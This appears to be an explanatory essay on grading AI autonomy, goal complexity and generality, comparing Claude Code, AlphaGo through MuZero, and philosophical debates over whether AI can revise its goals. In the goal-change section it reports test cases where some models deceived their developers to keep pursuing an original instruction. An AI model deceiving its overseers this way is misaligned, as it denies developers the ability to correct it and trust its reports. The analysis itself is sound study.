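*How are AI agents used?* (2026) argues that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it rather than on which tools it has, and notes that users can set Claude Code to complete many steps from a single prompt. Staufer and colleagues found that such agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files. Claude Code fits A.3 when those confirmations are switched on. If a programmer lets it work freely in one folder but requires it to ask before acting anywhere else, it fits A.4, because it can do all the work in certain circumstances.

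The agent's efficacy depends on what it can access. If it can change only a copy of a company's website on a programmer's laptop, E.3 seems right, by analogy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it can change the live site and its customer records, E.4 would fit better.

Claude Code fits GC.4, since it can divide a large job into dependent parts and revise its plan when a test fails. GC.5 would require it to generate its own goals without limit, but in ordinary use it works on what the user asks for. It is unclear whether adding tools raises this grade. *How are AI agents used?* attributes goal complexity to the model's ability to choose suitable steps, the amount of text it can handle at once and its memory, but not to its tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that access to outside knowledge can raise goal complexity by letting an agent update its picture of the world. Both views have some merit, since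 a model needs a railway timetable to plan a complicated journey well, even though having the timetable doesn't improve its planning ability.

Claude Code can safely be rated at least G.3 for generality. Staufer and colleagues count it as general-purpose, although Anthropic advertises it for coding, because it can do many other kinds of work by writing and running code. Whether it reaches G.4 depends on how strictly the grader judges success.

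| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier read by a doctor | A.1, or not applicable | E.2 | GC.0 | G.1 | Our application |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
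| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
| Claude Code | A.3 to A.4 | E.3 to E.4 | GC.4 | G.3 to G.4 | Our application |

The systems can't be ranked in a single order because ChatGPT-3.5 ranks above AlphaGo on everything except autonomy, and the Waymo car ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality.

Claude Code's ranges arise because people set it up differently. Staufer and colleagues similarly placed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites, at levels 2 to 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale of five user roles. They also warn that the chat window looks the same whether the user is asking a question or starting actions on the web, so users may not expect a request to have real consequences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment.

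### Why does AlphaGo get only A.3?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo an autonomy grade of A.3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lower than a self-driving taxi that sometimes asks for help. This may seem odd because AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but they also count work it doesn't do, such as starting the game and enforcing the tournament's rules, as part of its job.

If we grade only play within the game, AlphaGo makes every decision for its side, which fits A.5, or A.4 if an operator stands by in case of a fault. An A.5 grade would not mean that AlphaGo is dangerous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy is undesirable in general, but they make an exception for systems that are robustly aligned, have very limited capabilities and can't affect anything outside a closed environment. AlphaGo plausibly qualifies, since it can only place stones on a board.

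Grading only the game can make the grade too high, because almost any program gets A.5 if its job is narrow enough. A noughts-and-crosses program would, and so would ChatGPT-3.5 if its whole job were to finish one reply. Including the surrounding work can make the grade too low. A Waymo car gets A.4 for driving, but it might drop to A.3 if the grade also covered deciding which city it serves, cleaning it and repairing it, which people do.

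Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to have defined the job more narrowly for the car than for AlphaGo. A passenger starts each trip by choosing a destination, much as an operator starts a game of Go, but only AlphaGo is graded lower for it. AlphaGo's grade for play within the game is therefore the fairer one to compare with the car's. The simplest remedy is to state the job along with the grade, such as "A.5 for choosing moves, A.3 for taking part in a tournament". Neither grade shows whether a system that can only try to win is autonomous in the philosophical sense.

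### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo's successors needed less and less help from people, so comparing them can show whether needing less help made them more autonomous, less specialised, or neither.

| System | What it no longer needed | What developers still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | | Expert games, hand-made Go features, the rules |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Expert games and nearly all hand-made features | The rules, the board's symmetries, search settings tuned for Go |
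| AlphaZero (2017) | Symmetries and nearly all game-specific tuning | The rules, and a way of encoding each game's board and moves |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, when looking ahead | The legal moves in the current position, and the result or score |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) names three limitations it still had: it played only Go, needed human games to begin its training and relied partly on hand-made features. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) gives the example of ladders, a common pattern in Go in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it to escape. AlphaGo's designers built information about ladders into its input.

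AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It used one network instead of AlphaGo's two, and its input was little more than the recent positions of the stones. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

AlphaZero's training shows how a program can learn without examples from people. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and an expected result, v. A tree search uses these estimates to look ahead, which produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

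(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is large when the network misjudged the result. If it expected 0.5 and lost, the term is (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which lacks the Go-specific features of AlphaGo Zero. Rotating or reflecting a Go board leaves the position equivalent, so AlphaGo Zero's developers could turn each training position into eight. That doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero does without it. The developers used the same search settings for Go, chess and shogi, except that they scaled the random exploration to the typical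 number of legal moves. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish and eight of 100 against Elmo, a champion shogi program. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

AlphaZero still had perfect knowledge of the rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move, which moves were legal, and when the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced all three uses with a learned model. MuZero turns what it observes into an internal state, then predicts how that state would change after a possible move and what reward would follow. The internal state only has to help predict good moves, rewards and results, so it doesn't have to resemble a board.

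MuZero still relied on the game's rules to identify legal moves, but only in the current position. When it searched ahead, it could continue past the end of a game, and it had to learn that nothing more would change after that point. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also played 57 Atari video games and beat the previous best program in 42 of them.

Extra planning with a learned model helped more in Go than in Atari games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report that increasing MuZero's planning time in Go from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move added more than 1,000 rating points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. In the Atari games, performance stopped improving at about 100 simulated sequences per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model of those games may have been less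 accurate.

### Did the later game players become less specialised?

AlphaGo Zero was just as specialised without the human games, since it still played only Go. Removing the game-specific design made the *algorithm* less specialised, because developers could use it to train a player for any of three games. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well.

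AlphaZero's chess network would need its input and output rebuilt before it could make a move in Go. It takes an 8 × 8 board with 119 layers of information and chooses from 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network takes a 19 × 19 board with 17 layers and chooses from 362.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI, also objected that these systems couldn't handle variations of a game without further training, as *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports. He disputed the claim that they learned from a blank slate, because human knowledge had gone into their design. Silver and colleagues list some of that knowledge themselves, including the rules and a network structure that matches the board's grid.

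AlphaZero fits G.2 as an algorithm for board games, but each trained network fits only G.1. MuZero's algorithm is broader because it can also learn video games from screen images. It probably still belongs at G.2, since all its tasks are games with a score, whereas G.3 requires success in domains as different as language and logic.

Morris and colleagues classify AlphaZero as Superhuman Narrow AI, the same category as Stockfish, which plays only chess. AlphaZero also learned two other board games, but their narrow category covers both G.1 and G.2, so their classification is consistent with rating it G.2. They rate AlphaGo one performance level lower, as Exceptional Narrow AI, perhaps because the top level requires a system to outperform every human and AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol, though they describe their placements as approximate. A car that could drive itself everywhere would be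 fully autonomous on the road but still narrow in their scheme.

### Did they become more autonomous?

AlphaZero and MuZero would probably get A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for the same reasons as AlphaGo, since someone still has to start them and run the tournament. If we grade only play within the game, AlphaGo is already at or near the top, so its successors have little room to score higher.

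The answer is different under an older definition of autonomy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig's view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero gained autonomy by learning without hand-made features, and MuZero by learning to predict a game's behaviour for itself. The case for counting AlphaGo Zero's training without human expert games as a gain is weaker, because the knowledge in those games came from Go players rather than AlphaGo's designers.

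Sifakis's five aspects of autonomy support the same conclusion about MuZero. One aspect is building a model of the surroundings, which programmers did for AlphaZero and MuZero does through training. A person playing against the programs would not notice this difference, but it would matter to a developer applying them to a new problem, such as controlling factory machinery. The developer would first have to write an accurate simulator of the factory for AlphaZero, whereas MuZero could learn from practice. With either program, the developer would still have to decide what to reward.

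## Does a system with fixed goals count as autonomous?

A chess program can play a whole match with nobody checking its moves. It has a lot of freedom in how it tries to win, but it can't choose a different goal. Engineers often regard this freedom over the means, or *executive autonomy*, as enough to make a system autonomous. Philosophers and some computer scientists also require *goal autonomy*, the ability to adopt, reject or generate one's own goals. Others treat freedom over goals as a matter of degree.

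These authors don't always mean the same thing by a goal. At least five different things go by that name.

### Five things called a goal

A *training loss* is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. AlphaZero's loss combines its network's errors in predicting game results and moves. In the first stage of a language model's training, the loss for each word is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The training software calculates the loss, and the finished model doesn't need it. A language model that has had only this first stage of training may not pursue any goal.

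A *reward* is a score for the result of a system's actions. AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game. Developers may reward a language-model agent later in its training, for example when its code passes a set of tests.

An *objective represented in the system* is something the running system uses to compare possible results. AlphaZero's is easy to find, because its network estimates the expected result of each position and its search favours moves that lead to higher estimates. Researchers have no reliable way to find the equivalent in a language model. A model that earned rewards for passing tests might have come to represent "working code", "passed tests", or something less clearly defined. The difference may not affect the model's behaviour until one of the tests contains a mistake.

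A *user's instruction* is a request for a particular result. A language-model agent gets a new instruction with each job. AlphaZero gets only a position to play from, so a parent cannot instruct it to let a six-year-old win.

A *self-made subgoal* is an intermediate result that the system itself has decided to aim for. A language-model agent often writes its subgoals down. AlphaZero's search only compares moves, and its programmers gave it no place to record an aim such as trapping the queen, though a commentator might describe its play that way. Something inside its network could still work like a subgoal.

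| Sense of "goal" | AlphaZero | A language-model agent asked to reduce an online shop's returns |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Errors in predicting results and moves | Errors in predicting the next word, then other losses in later training |
| Reward | 1, 0 or −1 at the end of a game | For example, a score for finishing practice tasks |
| Represented objective | The expected result of the game | Unknown |
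| User's instruction | None, apart from the starting position | "Reduce our returns" |
| Self-made subgoal | None that it records | "Find out which shoes customers send back most often" |

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act makes a related distinction, defining an AI system partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives". According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), developers encode explicit objectives directly, for example as a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives may arise from the training data, and people can deduce them from the system's behaviour. The guidelines also separate a system's objectives from its intended purpose. A company's assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and the purpose of helping a particular department do its work. It could answer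 every question correctly and still be little help if nobody has integrated it into the department's work.

The meaning of "fixed goal" is clear for AlphaZero. Once training ends, the program compares positions by the same measure, expected result, in every game until somebody retrains it. A language-model agent's instructions change from job to job, and its subgoals change within a job. Only what training has built into the weights stays fixed, and that is the hardest of the five to identify.

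### Freedom to choose the means

Many engineering definitions take the goal as given. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote one by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who describes agents as computer systems capable of autonomous action "in order to meet their design objectives". In the 1990s, Pattie Maes, who studied software agents at MIT, similarly defined autonomous agents by the goals or tasks for which people design them.

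*Autonomous Systems*, a glossary entry by the German research institute bidt, gives two more definitions. Acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, calls a system autonomous only if it can reach a predetermined goal independently, adapting to the situation without human control or detailed programming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines an unmanned vehicle's autonomy as its own ability to achieve the goals assigned by a human operator or another system.

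These definitions suit people who build, test or supervise machines. A driverless lorry that misjudges a bend is equally dangerous whether or not it could have changed its goal. Testers can also check fairly easily whether the lorry completes a journey without help, but no standard test can establish that a goal is the lorry's own.

If executive autonomy only means working without a person, a thermostat has it. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis doesn't call the thermostat autonomous, partly because its set of goals is fixed. His definition requires an agent to achieve a set of goals by its own means while adapting to changes in its surroundings, but it doesn't require the agent to make those goals. His chess-playing robot can't change the object of the game, just as the thermostat can't change its target temperature. But the robot chooses between strategies, each of which corresponds to a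 subgoal, while the thermostat falls short because it has nothing to choose or interpret.

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) argue in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous system needs the right kinds of goals and the ability to select among them, but doesn't have to create new ones. They also hold that a fully deterministic machine could meet this standard, even though autonomous systems tend to look nondeterministic. A household robot that decides when to stop cleaning and recharge, or when to leave a room because someone is asleep there, comes much closer to the standard than AlphaZero, which has only one goal.

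The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold for autonomy. Its definition covers systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which recital 12 explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes this to exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies its output. ChatGPT-3.5 answering a single question would qualify, as would AlphaZero choosing a single move. Neither the Act nor the guidelines require a system to choose its own objectives.

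Autonomy is only one of the Act's conditions for an AI system. A simple thermostat works without human intervention, but it isn't an AI system under the Act because recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The guidelines also tie autonomy to the ability to infer outputs from inputs, so it's unclear whether the thermostat fails only the inference condition or the autonomy condition as well. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision. A low threshold for autonomy makes sense in a law that has to decide which products it covers, but it doesn't help compare the systems that meet it.

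### Goals of the system's own

Philosophers have long objected that a servant who may choose how to carry out every order is still a servant. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi brought a version of this idea into research on software agents in the 1990s. He argued that an autonomous agent adopts another's goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has. A plumber who mends a stranger's tap meets this condition, because she wants the fee and could refuse the job.

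Luck and d'Inverno made a similar distinction in a formal hierarchy of objects, agents and autonomous agents. An agent is an object with goals, and an autonomous agent is an agent with motivations. Somebody else can give a system a goal, but motivations lead it to generate or adopt its own. For example, a museum guide robot with a lasting preference for unfamiliar rooms might decide to explore the east wing today and the basement tomorrow. It would have motivations in roughly this sense even if its programmers had given it that preference, so a system can have its own goals without being free of outside influence.

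The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) also calls a system autonomous if it can change "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or supervision. It defines automation as functioning without human intervention under specified conditions. By these definitions, AlphaZero is automated during a game but not autonomous.

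The word "or" makes the standard slightly less demanding than it first appears. Suppose a robot that is permitted to deliver parcels on a university campus starts taking them into the town on its own initiative. It would count as autonomous because it has changed its domain of use, even though its goal is the same. Most people would say that the robot had broken its rules, and a manufacturer would be unlikely to advertise this kind of autonomy.

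The same standard defines an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". An autonomous AI system would therefore need human-defined objectives that it could change, which is possible but rare. A note adds that AI systems operate with varying levels of automation. The EU AI Act uses a similar phrase but refers to levels of autonomy, by which it means something close to what ISO/IEC calls automation.

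ISO/IEC describes a system as *heteronomous* if it operates under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. But in its statement of purpose, ISO/IEC's later *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) places heteronomous systems on a spectrum from no external control to direct control. A car that nobody can control from outside could then be heteronomous, presumably because people still set its goal. ISO's draft robotics vocabulary defines autonomy differently, as performing intended tasks without human intervention, based on the robot's current state and what it senses. A robot vacuum cleaner could therefore be autonomous under ISO's robotics vocabulary but only automated under ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary.

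### Why an agent might keep its final goal

If autonomy requires the ability to change one's final goal, it matters whether a capable AI system would ever do so. Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that it could. His opponents include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whose reasoning he calls the *finality argument*.

The argument starts from the idea that a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal. Changing that goal is itself an action, and it normally makes the current goal less likely to be achieved. Suppose a factory agent's final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It expects to make 1,000,000 clips this year if it keeps the goal, or 10,000 clips and 2,000,000 staples if it rewrites the goal to favour staples. Staples count for nothing under its current goal, so it compares only the numbers of clips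 and keeps the goal.

This alarms Bostrom, because an extremely capable agent with a foolish goal would pursue it without limit. His best-known example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. The same reasoning is a reason for hope, since an AI with the goal of serving humanity should go on serving it.

The arithmetic establishes only a strong tendency for the agent to keep its goal, with exceptions that may be rare. If a rival factory credibly promised to make 3,000,000 extra clips on condition that the agent switch its goal to staples, switching would serve its present goal better.

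The argument also doesn't explain why AlphaZero's goal is fixed. AlphaZero can only choose moves, and no chess move rewrites its objective. The imaginary factory agent could rewrite its goal but always decides not to. ISO/IEC's definition requires a system to be capable of modifying its goal. The factory agent arguably is, so it might count as autonomous even though it always pursues paper clips.

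*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig, raises a different problem with the finality argument, which assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so an agent could change its utility function by mistake. A real agent may also depart from strict maximisation, for instance by accepting a good enough action when time is short or by avoiding risk. It might then sometimes change its utility function deliberately.

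These are good reasons not to rely on an AI system's goals staying the same, but they are weaker evidence of autonomy. An agent that corrupts its own objective by accident hasn't chosen a new goal, just as a man who loses his love of music after a head injury hasn't decided to give up music. Only the deliberate changes that Dennis mentions would resemble choosing a goal.

### Totschnig's case for revision

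Totschnig begins with two objections to the finality argument that he considers inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes abandon a political cause for their family, or the reverse, so a machine could do something similar. The second is that an intelligent agent would surely notice that making endless paper clips is absurd. Defenders of the argument reply to the first that human minds are the messy product of evolution and often have no final goal, so people who reorient their lives aren't replacing one. They reply to the second that it is a mistake to expect human good sense from a machine.

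Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's paper, suspects that everyone in this discussion assumes one should project a human self-image onto future AI, and disagrees only about which image. His suspicion has some force against both sides, because an agent that maximises a single number looks like an economist's ideal of a person, and an agent that questions its purpose looks like a philosopher's.

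Totschnig's main argument is that a goal can't stay separate from the agent's understanding of the world. In an example he takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, an agent that makes paper clips has to decide whether something with the right shape still counts as a paper clip when no paper or people remain for it to be useful to. If the agent decides it doesn't, it will stop well before it has converted the universe into paper clips. Petersen thought that a technical description of the alloy, shape and size might avoid the problem. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. Scientists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second, so a change in physical theory could change what the description means.

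Suppose physicists in 1880 had built a learning machine and told it to measure the earth's speed through the aether, a substance they believed carried light. If the machine learned that there is no aether, it would have to decide whether to give up or measure something else the physicists would have wanted to know. Totschnig regards reinterpreting a goal in this way as full autonomy for all practical purposes, because the agent determines what its goal will actually be.

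That goes too far for many cases. A translator who puzzles over an ambiguous word in a contract is still trying to work out what the parties meant, not writing a contract of her own. But if the evidence about their intentions runs out, she has to choose, and the result partly reflects her own judgement. An agent's freedom in interpreting its goal likewise depends on how much the goal's wording and history leave open. As Totschnig notes, Bostrom himself accepts that an AI might find that its earlier ways of thinking about values rested on confusion.

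Totschnig makes a further argument that he calls incontrovertible. An AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal needs support from some value or principle, and that a goal without it is "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only goals it considered valid.

Totschnig moves too quickly from what a system knows to what it cares about. A woman may understand that she craves sugar only because sweet food was scarce among her distant ancestors, and still crave it. An AI could likewise conclude that no principle supports making paper clips and go on making them, if the part of the system that chooses actions doesn't respond to such conclusions. Whether it responds depends on how developers build and train it, which Totschnig's argument doesn't settle.

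He also claims that on each of the four main philosophical views of where values come from (the objective world, reason, evolution or the subject's own will), an AI would change its original goal. This seems least secure for the last view, because an AI that already wills paper clips could affirm that goal. But he only needs to show that an AI could revise its goal, and the finality argument doesn't rule that out for agents that don't judge everything by a single fixed standard.

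If Totschnig is right, people needn't fear an AI fixated on making paper clips, but they also can't count on an obedient superhuman servant. He doesn't claim that anyone can build a fully autonomous AI today. He points out that a self-driving car can't learn about anything outside road traffic, so it can't form a view of the world in which driving passengers safely no longer makes sense.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, treat goal change as a present danger. They say tests of advanced models by Meinke and colleagues have already produced real cases of agents modifying their goals. The five senses of "goal" help to judge this claim. In many of those tests, the researchers gave the model a goal in its instructions and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models deceived the developers to keep pursuing the original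 instruction. That is worrying, but it looks more like keeping a goal than changing it.

### Freedom over goals in degrees

It may be better to ask how much of its goal structure a system can change. Adewumi and colleagues use Bernard Zeigler's three-level scale from 1990. At the first level, a system achieves objectives set by others. At the second, it adapts to changes in its environment, and at the third, it develops its own objectives. The scale includes goal autonomy, but it has no levels between adapting a route and inventing a purpose.

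Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest grade of goal complexity, GC.5, is for an agent that generates its own "goal structures" without limit and interprets vague objectives. This could describe an agent that creates endless new subgoals under a final goal it can't change, or one that also replaces the final goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy separately, so a system could reach full autonomy, A.5, with a goal that never changes.

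Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, proposed a design in 2022 that shows how much freedom can exist beneath a fixed goal. One module, the world model, predicts what would happen after a possible series of actions. Another, the cost module, assigns each predicted state a number for how undesirable it is, and the system looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

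The intrinsic cost (IC) is hard-wired, so learning can't alter it. TC comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict later intrinsic costs. IC and TC can each contain several terms, and another module can change their weights to suit the task.

A household robot built on this plan might have intrinsic costs for a flat battery and for bumping into people. It can learn that the stairs are risky and attach a cost to standing near them. It can give more weight to its battery when nobody is at home. It might also form the subgoal of moving a chair that blocks its charger, even though nobody programmed that subgoal. It still can't learn to treat bumping into people as harmless, although it may fail to notice that it has done so. LeCun called this a path towards *autonomous* machine intelligence, and an engineer would find that use of the word normal. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the robot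 would have to change its goal or its domain of use to qualify as autonomous.

Dennis describes a comparable hierarchy in which the goal of maximising paper clips sits below the goal of serving humanity. If the agent judges that the world has enough clips, it drops that goal and starts making something more useful. Totschnig would probably still deny that the agent is fully autonomous, because its top goal is fixed. Dennis doubts that a fixed top goal is enough to rule out full autonomy, because an agent that serves humanity by adopting and dropping many short-term goals would behave so flexibly that many people would call it fully autonomous.

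Her doubt is reasonable, because a fixed goal can constrain an agent a great deal or hardly at all. "Win this game of chess" rules out nearly everything an agent might do, while "serve humanity" is compatible with running a hospital or composing songs. It seems strange to say that both goals leave an agent equally unfree just because it can't replace either of them. Dennis also points out that people might impose unchangeable values on an AI and leave it free to choose its goals within them. Whether that would be full autonomy depends on how we define the word, but such an AI would be very different from AlphaZero.

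### By what standard could a system choose?

A second version of the finality argument applies to people as well as machines. To change a final goal for a reason, an agent would need a higher standard by which to judge it. But that standard would then be the real final goal, and one could ask how the agent came to choose it. This chain of standards either goes on for ever or ends with one that the agent didn't choose.

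No person has ever chosen all of their standards from nothing. If autonomy required that, nobody would be autonomous, and the term could not be used to distinguish people from machines or one machine from another.

An agent with several values can avoid the regress, because it can judge each value by the others. Consider a lawyer who values her career, her children and honesty, and doesn't always put the same one first. When her firm expects her to mislead a client, she has a reason, based on honesty, to value her career less. A year later, her love for her children may give her a reason to tell a kind lie. She can revise any of her values in this way without needing a standard independent of them all.

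A pure paper clip maximiser can't revise its goal in this way, since it has only one value and nothing to judge it by. The lawyer's untidy mind makes reasoned revision possible, though defenders of the finality argument regard the untidiness as a flaw that good programming would avoid. Advanced AI systems may also turn out to be untidy. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing and then on many kinds of feedback, rather than writing a utility function that lists everything it should care about. This training could easily leave it with several conflicting tendencies. Such a model may resemble the lawyer more than the maximiser, though a conflict between tendencies isn't yet a considered judgement about them.

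### The comparison with inborn drives

People don't choose to feel hunger, fear or affection for their children. Adewumi and colleagues note that genes and environment shape human goals, and conclude that autonomy is relative. LeCun's fixed cost module resembles hunger. If inborn drives don't prevent people from being autonomous, it is unclear why a built-in objective should prevent a machine from being autonomous.

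One answer is that people can act against their drives. A prisoner on hunger strike feels hungry but refuses to eat because something else matters more to her. AlphaZero has no goal that could outweigh winning, and it sacrifices its queen only when it calculates that this improves its chance of winning. LeCun's robot falls in between, since it could let its battery run flat to avoid hitting someone. But it would be weighing one built-in goal against another, and some philosophers would say the prisoner is doing the same.

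Somebody chose the machine's objective for a purpose, whereas nobody designed human hunger, but this difference seems to matter less to autonomy than it first appears. Suppose a couple who wanted a pianist in the family selected an embryo for its predisposition to love music. If their daughter grew up to love the piano, and could have given it up, it would be odd to deny that her ambition to play was her own.

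Continuing control is harder to dismiss. A company can retrain its model at any time to remove a goal it dislikes, whereas the couple can't change their daughter's tastes when she turns thirty. The company may have excellent reasons to keep that power, and Adewumi and colleagues would want it to. But as long as the company has the power and uses it, the system controls its goals only within limits the company can change.

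A fuller comparison with living things would also include self-maintenance. *In Search of "Autonomy"* distinguishes autonomy as self-motivation from the biological independence of organisms that maintain their own organisation in a changeable environment. Hunger involves both, since it motivates an animal and keeps it alive. AlphaZero's objective is unrelated to keeping the program running, which depends on other people paying for the electricity.

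### Three cases

Examples show most clearly how these views differ. Suppose the manager of a food bank gives a language-model agent access to the stock records, the volunteers' rota and the email account, and tells it to "make the place work better".

| System | If freedom over means is enough | If goals must be the system's own | If goal freedom comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Autonomous only on the loosest definitions, since it has no means to choose between | Not autonomous | None |
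| AlphaZero | Autonomous while it plays | Not autonomous | Almost none: it chooses moves but always plays to win |
| Food-bank agent | Autonomous if it works without approval | Probably not autonomous, since it is carrying out a request | Considerable: it makes subgoals and partly decides what "better" means |

The food-bank agent is the hardest of the three to place. It might try to shorten the queue, throw away less food or reach families who don't come. These are separate results that can conflict. Shortening the queue could mean less choice for each family, and reaching more families could make the queue longer. The agent decides which improvement to pursue, so it fills in part of the goal itself and has more than executive autonomy. It doesn't have full goal autonomy, because the manager supplied the request and can later tell it that she only meant the queue.

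The graded view describes this agent best, because the other two have to ignore either its choice between improvements or the manager's authority over it. A single word such as "autonomous" would still tell the manager very little. She would learn more from a statement that the agent may choose its own priorities and subgoals but can't change its permissions, and that she can overrule it at any time. The statement would leave out what training has built into the agent's weights, because nobody can yet determine that reliably, though it could affect how the agent interprets "better".

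## How does self-supervised learning change the classification?

The language model inside the food-bank agent was first trained to predict text, not to manage stock or answer email, and at that stage its developers had no particular job in mind for it. Most classification schemes rely on the assumption that somebody has decided what a system is for, which is hard to say of a model like this.

### Targets that come from the data

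In self-supervised learning, a language model's developers split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. If each word is one token, "The soup needs salt" gives three exercises: predict "soup" after "The", "needs" after "The soup", and "salt" after "The soup needs". Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI, observes in the essay *Simulators* (2022) that the line between question and answer keeps moving. Here "needs" is the answer in the second exercise and part of the question in the third.

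The loss is the average of −log p over the N tokens that the model predicts:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the token that actually came next. If the model gave "soup", "needs" and "salt" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25, the three losses are about 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.46.

Developers can train a model on pictures and video in a similar way by hiding parts of them. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a video model from Meta that learns to reduce

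‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁.

Here y is a complete video clip and x is the same clip with some patches removed. The encoder, E, is a network that turns video into lists of numbers, called a representation. The predictor, P, uses the representation of the visible parts and markers Δ for the positions of the missing patches to estimate the representation of those patches. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the estimate and the target.

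The target comes from E′, a slowly changing copy of the encoder that sees the whole clip. Training doesn't adjust E′ directly to make the prediction easier. Without these precautions, the encoder could learn to output the same numbers for every video, and the predictions would always match the target but be useless because they contained no information about the video.

V-JEPA 2 predicts a representation of the missing pixels rather than the pixels themselves. A model that predicted pixels would have to guess the position of every blade of grass in a field, whereas a representation can leave out the grass and keep the path of a ball rolling across the field. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" self-supervised learning.

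*The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) divides machine learning into supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Self-supervised learning fits this division awkwardly because it needs no labels from people, like unsupervised learning, but each training example has a correct answer, as in supervised learning.

| Kind of training | An exercise with film reviews | Source of the target or score |
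|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Say whether a review is positive | A person's label on that review |
| Reinforcement | Write a review | A score for the finished review |
| Self-supervised | Predict the next word of a review | The review itself |

The labels or the score show what the developers wanted the system to do. Predicting the next word is also a task, but few people want it done for its own sake. Its value comes from what a model has to learn to do it well.

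### A classifier that nobody trained

Suppose a cinema chain wants to sort its customers' reviews into positive and negative. It has no labelled reviews, only a *base model*, which is a model after self-supervised training and before any further tuning. One review reads "I checked my watch four times, and the ending made no sense." The chain's programmer adds the words "Overall, the film was" and looks up the probabilities of two possible next words. The model gives "bad" 0.08 and "good" 0.02. Other words share the remaining 0.90, but the programmer ignores them and calculates

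0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8.

The program therefore labels the review negative, with a score of 80%.

This works because many of the reviews in the model's training text contain a verdict. To predict the words of the verdict, the model had to learn which complaints and compliments tend to come with them. It therefore learned to detect opinions without being explicitly trained to do so.

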